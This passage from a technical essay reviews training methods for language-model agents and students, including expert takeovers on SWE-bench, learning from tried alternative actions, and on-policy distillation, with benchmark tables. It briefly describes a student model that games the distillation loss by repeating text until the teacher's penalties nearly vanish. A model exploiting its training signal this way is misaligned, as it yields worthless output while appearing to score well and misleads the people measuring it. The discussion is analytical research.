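In one recorded run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. Under DAgger, the expert would instead have supplied one action at each of the student's turns. A single action is hard to check, whereas unit tests can be run on a finished repair. However, having the expert take over loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

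The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The student models had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 expert runs.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| Takeovers, with the student's turns in the loss | 31.8% |
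| Takeovers, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The student trained on the mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 complete runs solved 23 more problems than the one trained on 2,000 complete expert runs, a relative gain of 13%. With 7-billion-parameter students, the relative gain over cloning was 14%. Takeovers worked best when combined with complete runs, which cover the states a good agent passes through.

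Training the larger student to copy its own turns removed almost all of the benefit, even though every run ended in a working repair. It made no difference for the smaller student. Ye and colleagues had found that masking errors hardly mattered, but their errors were random, while a student's habits are systematic. A model that tends to keep rereading the same file is likely to do so more after training on runs that contain the habit.

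Lauffer and colleagues didn't test recovery separately by starting the trained students from the same off-course states, but they did have another language model sort the failures. Among failed runs that never produced a patch, about half ended in a loop, whether the student had trained on complete expert runs (50.0%) or on the mixtures (51.9% and 53.7%). There is therefore no sign that takeovers taught students to escape from loops, and the gain may have come from something else. The timing of the takeover made little difference. Students trained on takeovers in turns 16 to 30 solved 32.6% of problems, compared with 31.0% for turns 0 to 6, a difference of eight problems.

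### Trying what the expert didn't do

An expert is not always available to take over. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses only recorded demonstrations and an environment in which the agent can act. At each state in a demonstration, the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, tries them and records what happens, without receiving a reward. For example, if the agent enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site, it records the error message.

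They tried two ways of using these records. In the first, the model learns to predict the state that follows each action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In the second, the model receives the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. In a shopping task with a $20 limit, it might write that a $30 red shirt matches the requested color but exceeds the budget, while the expert's $15 blue shirt meets both requirements. The model then trains on producing the explanation followed by the expert's action.

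Both methods beat plain cloning on all eight benchmarks with all three models. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rates, in percent, on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Expert data only | Predicting results | Explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
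| Tau-Bench (using tools over several turns) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (tasks on websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On WebShop, the method beat cloning on the full set of demonstrations while using only an eighth of them. Seeing the results of alternative actions seems to be essential. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing those results, its success rate on WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below plain cloning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such reasons may contain invented facts.

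The agent learns from its mistakes what an action leads to, but it still learns which actions to take only in states from the expert's demonstrations. After the invalid date, the training data contains the error message but no response to it. In the car example, the method should mainly make the car less likely to leave its lane, with at most an indirect effect on its chance of returning. An agent that can predict an error message may cope with it better when it appears, but the experiments didn't test this.

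### When the teacher continues the mistake

A language model that takes over flawed reasoning may continue it, unlike a driver who takes over a car on the wrong side of the line and steers back. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities after a failed prefix as a mixture of two responses, one that continues the failed reasoning for consistency and one that turns back towards a correct solution, and the student learns from both.

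Fu and colleagues show an extreme case in which the student kept repeating the same text. After enough repetitions, another repetition is the most likely continuation under the teacher too, so the penalties nearly vanished. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the behavior is probable under the teacher. The repeated text was probable under the teacher but worthless.

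In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), an already capable student model trained only on problems it had failed. Its divergence from the teacher model fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems. This is consistent with the teacher reinforcing wrong reasoning. Training directly on reference solutions didn't solve the problem either, so the teacher's guidance may not be the only cause.

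Zu and colleagues measured how well the teacher could recover. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, their student solved 73.8% alone and their teacher solved 85.8%. When the teacher had to continue an answer the student had started, its accuracy fell as the student's part got longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the student's correct and incorrect answers, and reports a marked fall for the incorrect ones.

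Some of this fall would occur with any teacher that continues a text without retracting anything. Once the student has written its whole answer, such a teacher has the same accuracy as the student, which is zero on incorrect answers. The measurements do show that these teachers often failed to go back and repair the error. Teachers like this lead to a large u, the cost of one wrong action in DAgger's bound.

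### Shorter prefixes or better-prepared teachers

Several remedies discard the part of the text where the teacher is least reliable. Zu and colleagues train on only the first 20% of each student answer. When they tested this step alone, the student's and teacher's most probable tokens also became more alike in the remaining 80%. Their full method scored up to 5.29 points higher than ordinary on-policy distillation, averaged over seven benchmarks, but it also shifts the loss towards forward KL where the two models' likely tokens overlap little. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole answer when the student is right and on an early part when it is wrong.

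These methods leave out many of the states that DAgger was meant to cover. If a student makes its first error halfway through an answer, training on the first fifth doesn't teach it what to do after that error. Scores still improved, which suggests that much of the benefit of on-policy distillation on these tasks comes from preventing early errors, and less from repairing later ones.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning before distillation to train the teacher to solve problems from prefixes that the student has written. This keeps the off-course states in the data and should improve the teacher's responses to them. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes further methods, in which the teacher rewrites the student's text or the two models take turns token by token. Lauffer and colleagues handle the problem more simply by using unit tests to discard any run in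 which the expert failed to fix the student's work.

### Access to the teacher and its errors

The teacher has to score new text throughout training, and the usual methods need its probabilities as well as its words. It also has to divide text into tokens the same way the student does. Otherwise, training may penalize the student for text that the teacher would have written with the same characters but different tokens. In Fu and colleagues' main mathematics test, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average score from 28.2 to 36.4. Ignoring the problematic tokens raised it to 40.7. Comparing several of the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the student's choice, gave 41.7, so most of the improvement over ordinary distillation could come from fixing the mismatch.

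The teacher need not be a larger model. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on company documents, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher then raised the score to 83%. A model can also serve as its own teacher if the teacher copy is shown the reference solution. *VISTA* (2026) describes two ways this can fail. The teacher may favor a shortcut that makes sense only to someone who knows the solution, or it may give a low probability to a sound step because the reference solution uses a different method.

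A student that matches its teacher perfectly also makes its teacher's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that distillation alone may not make summaries more accurate, because large models also make claims the source article doesn't support. They therefore added a reward from a separate model for summaries that follow from the article. With this reward, the student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's.
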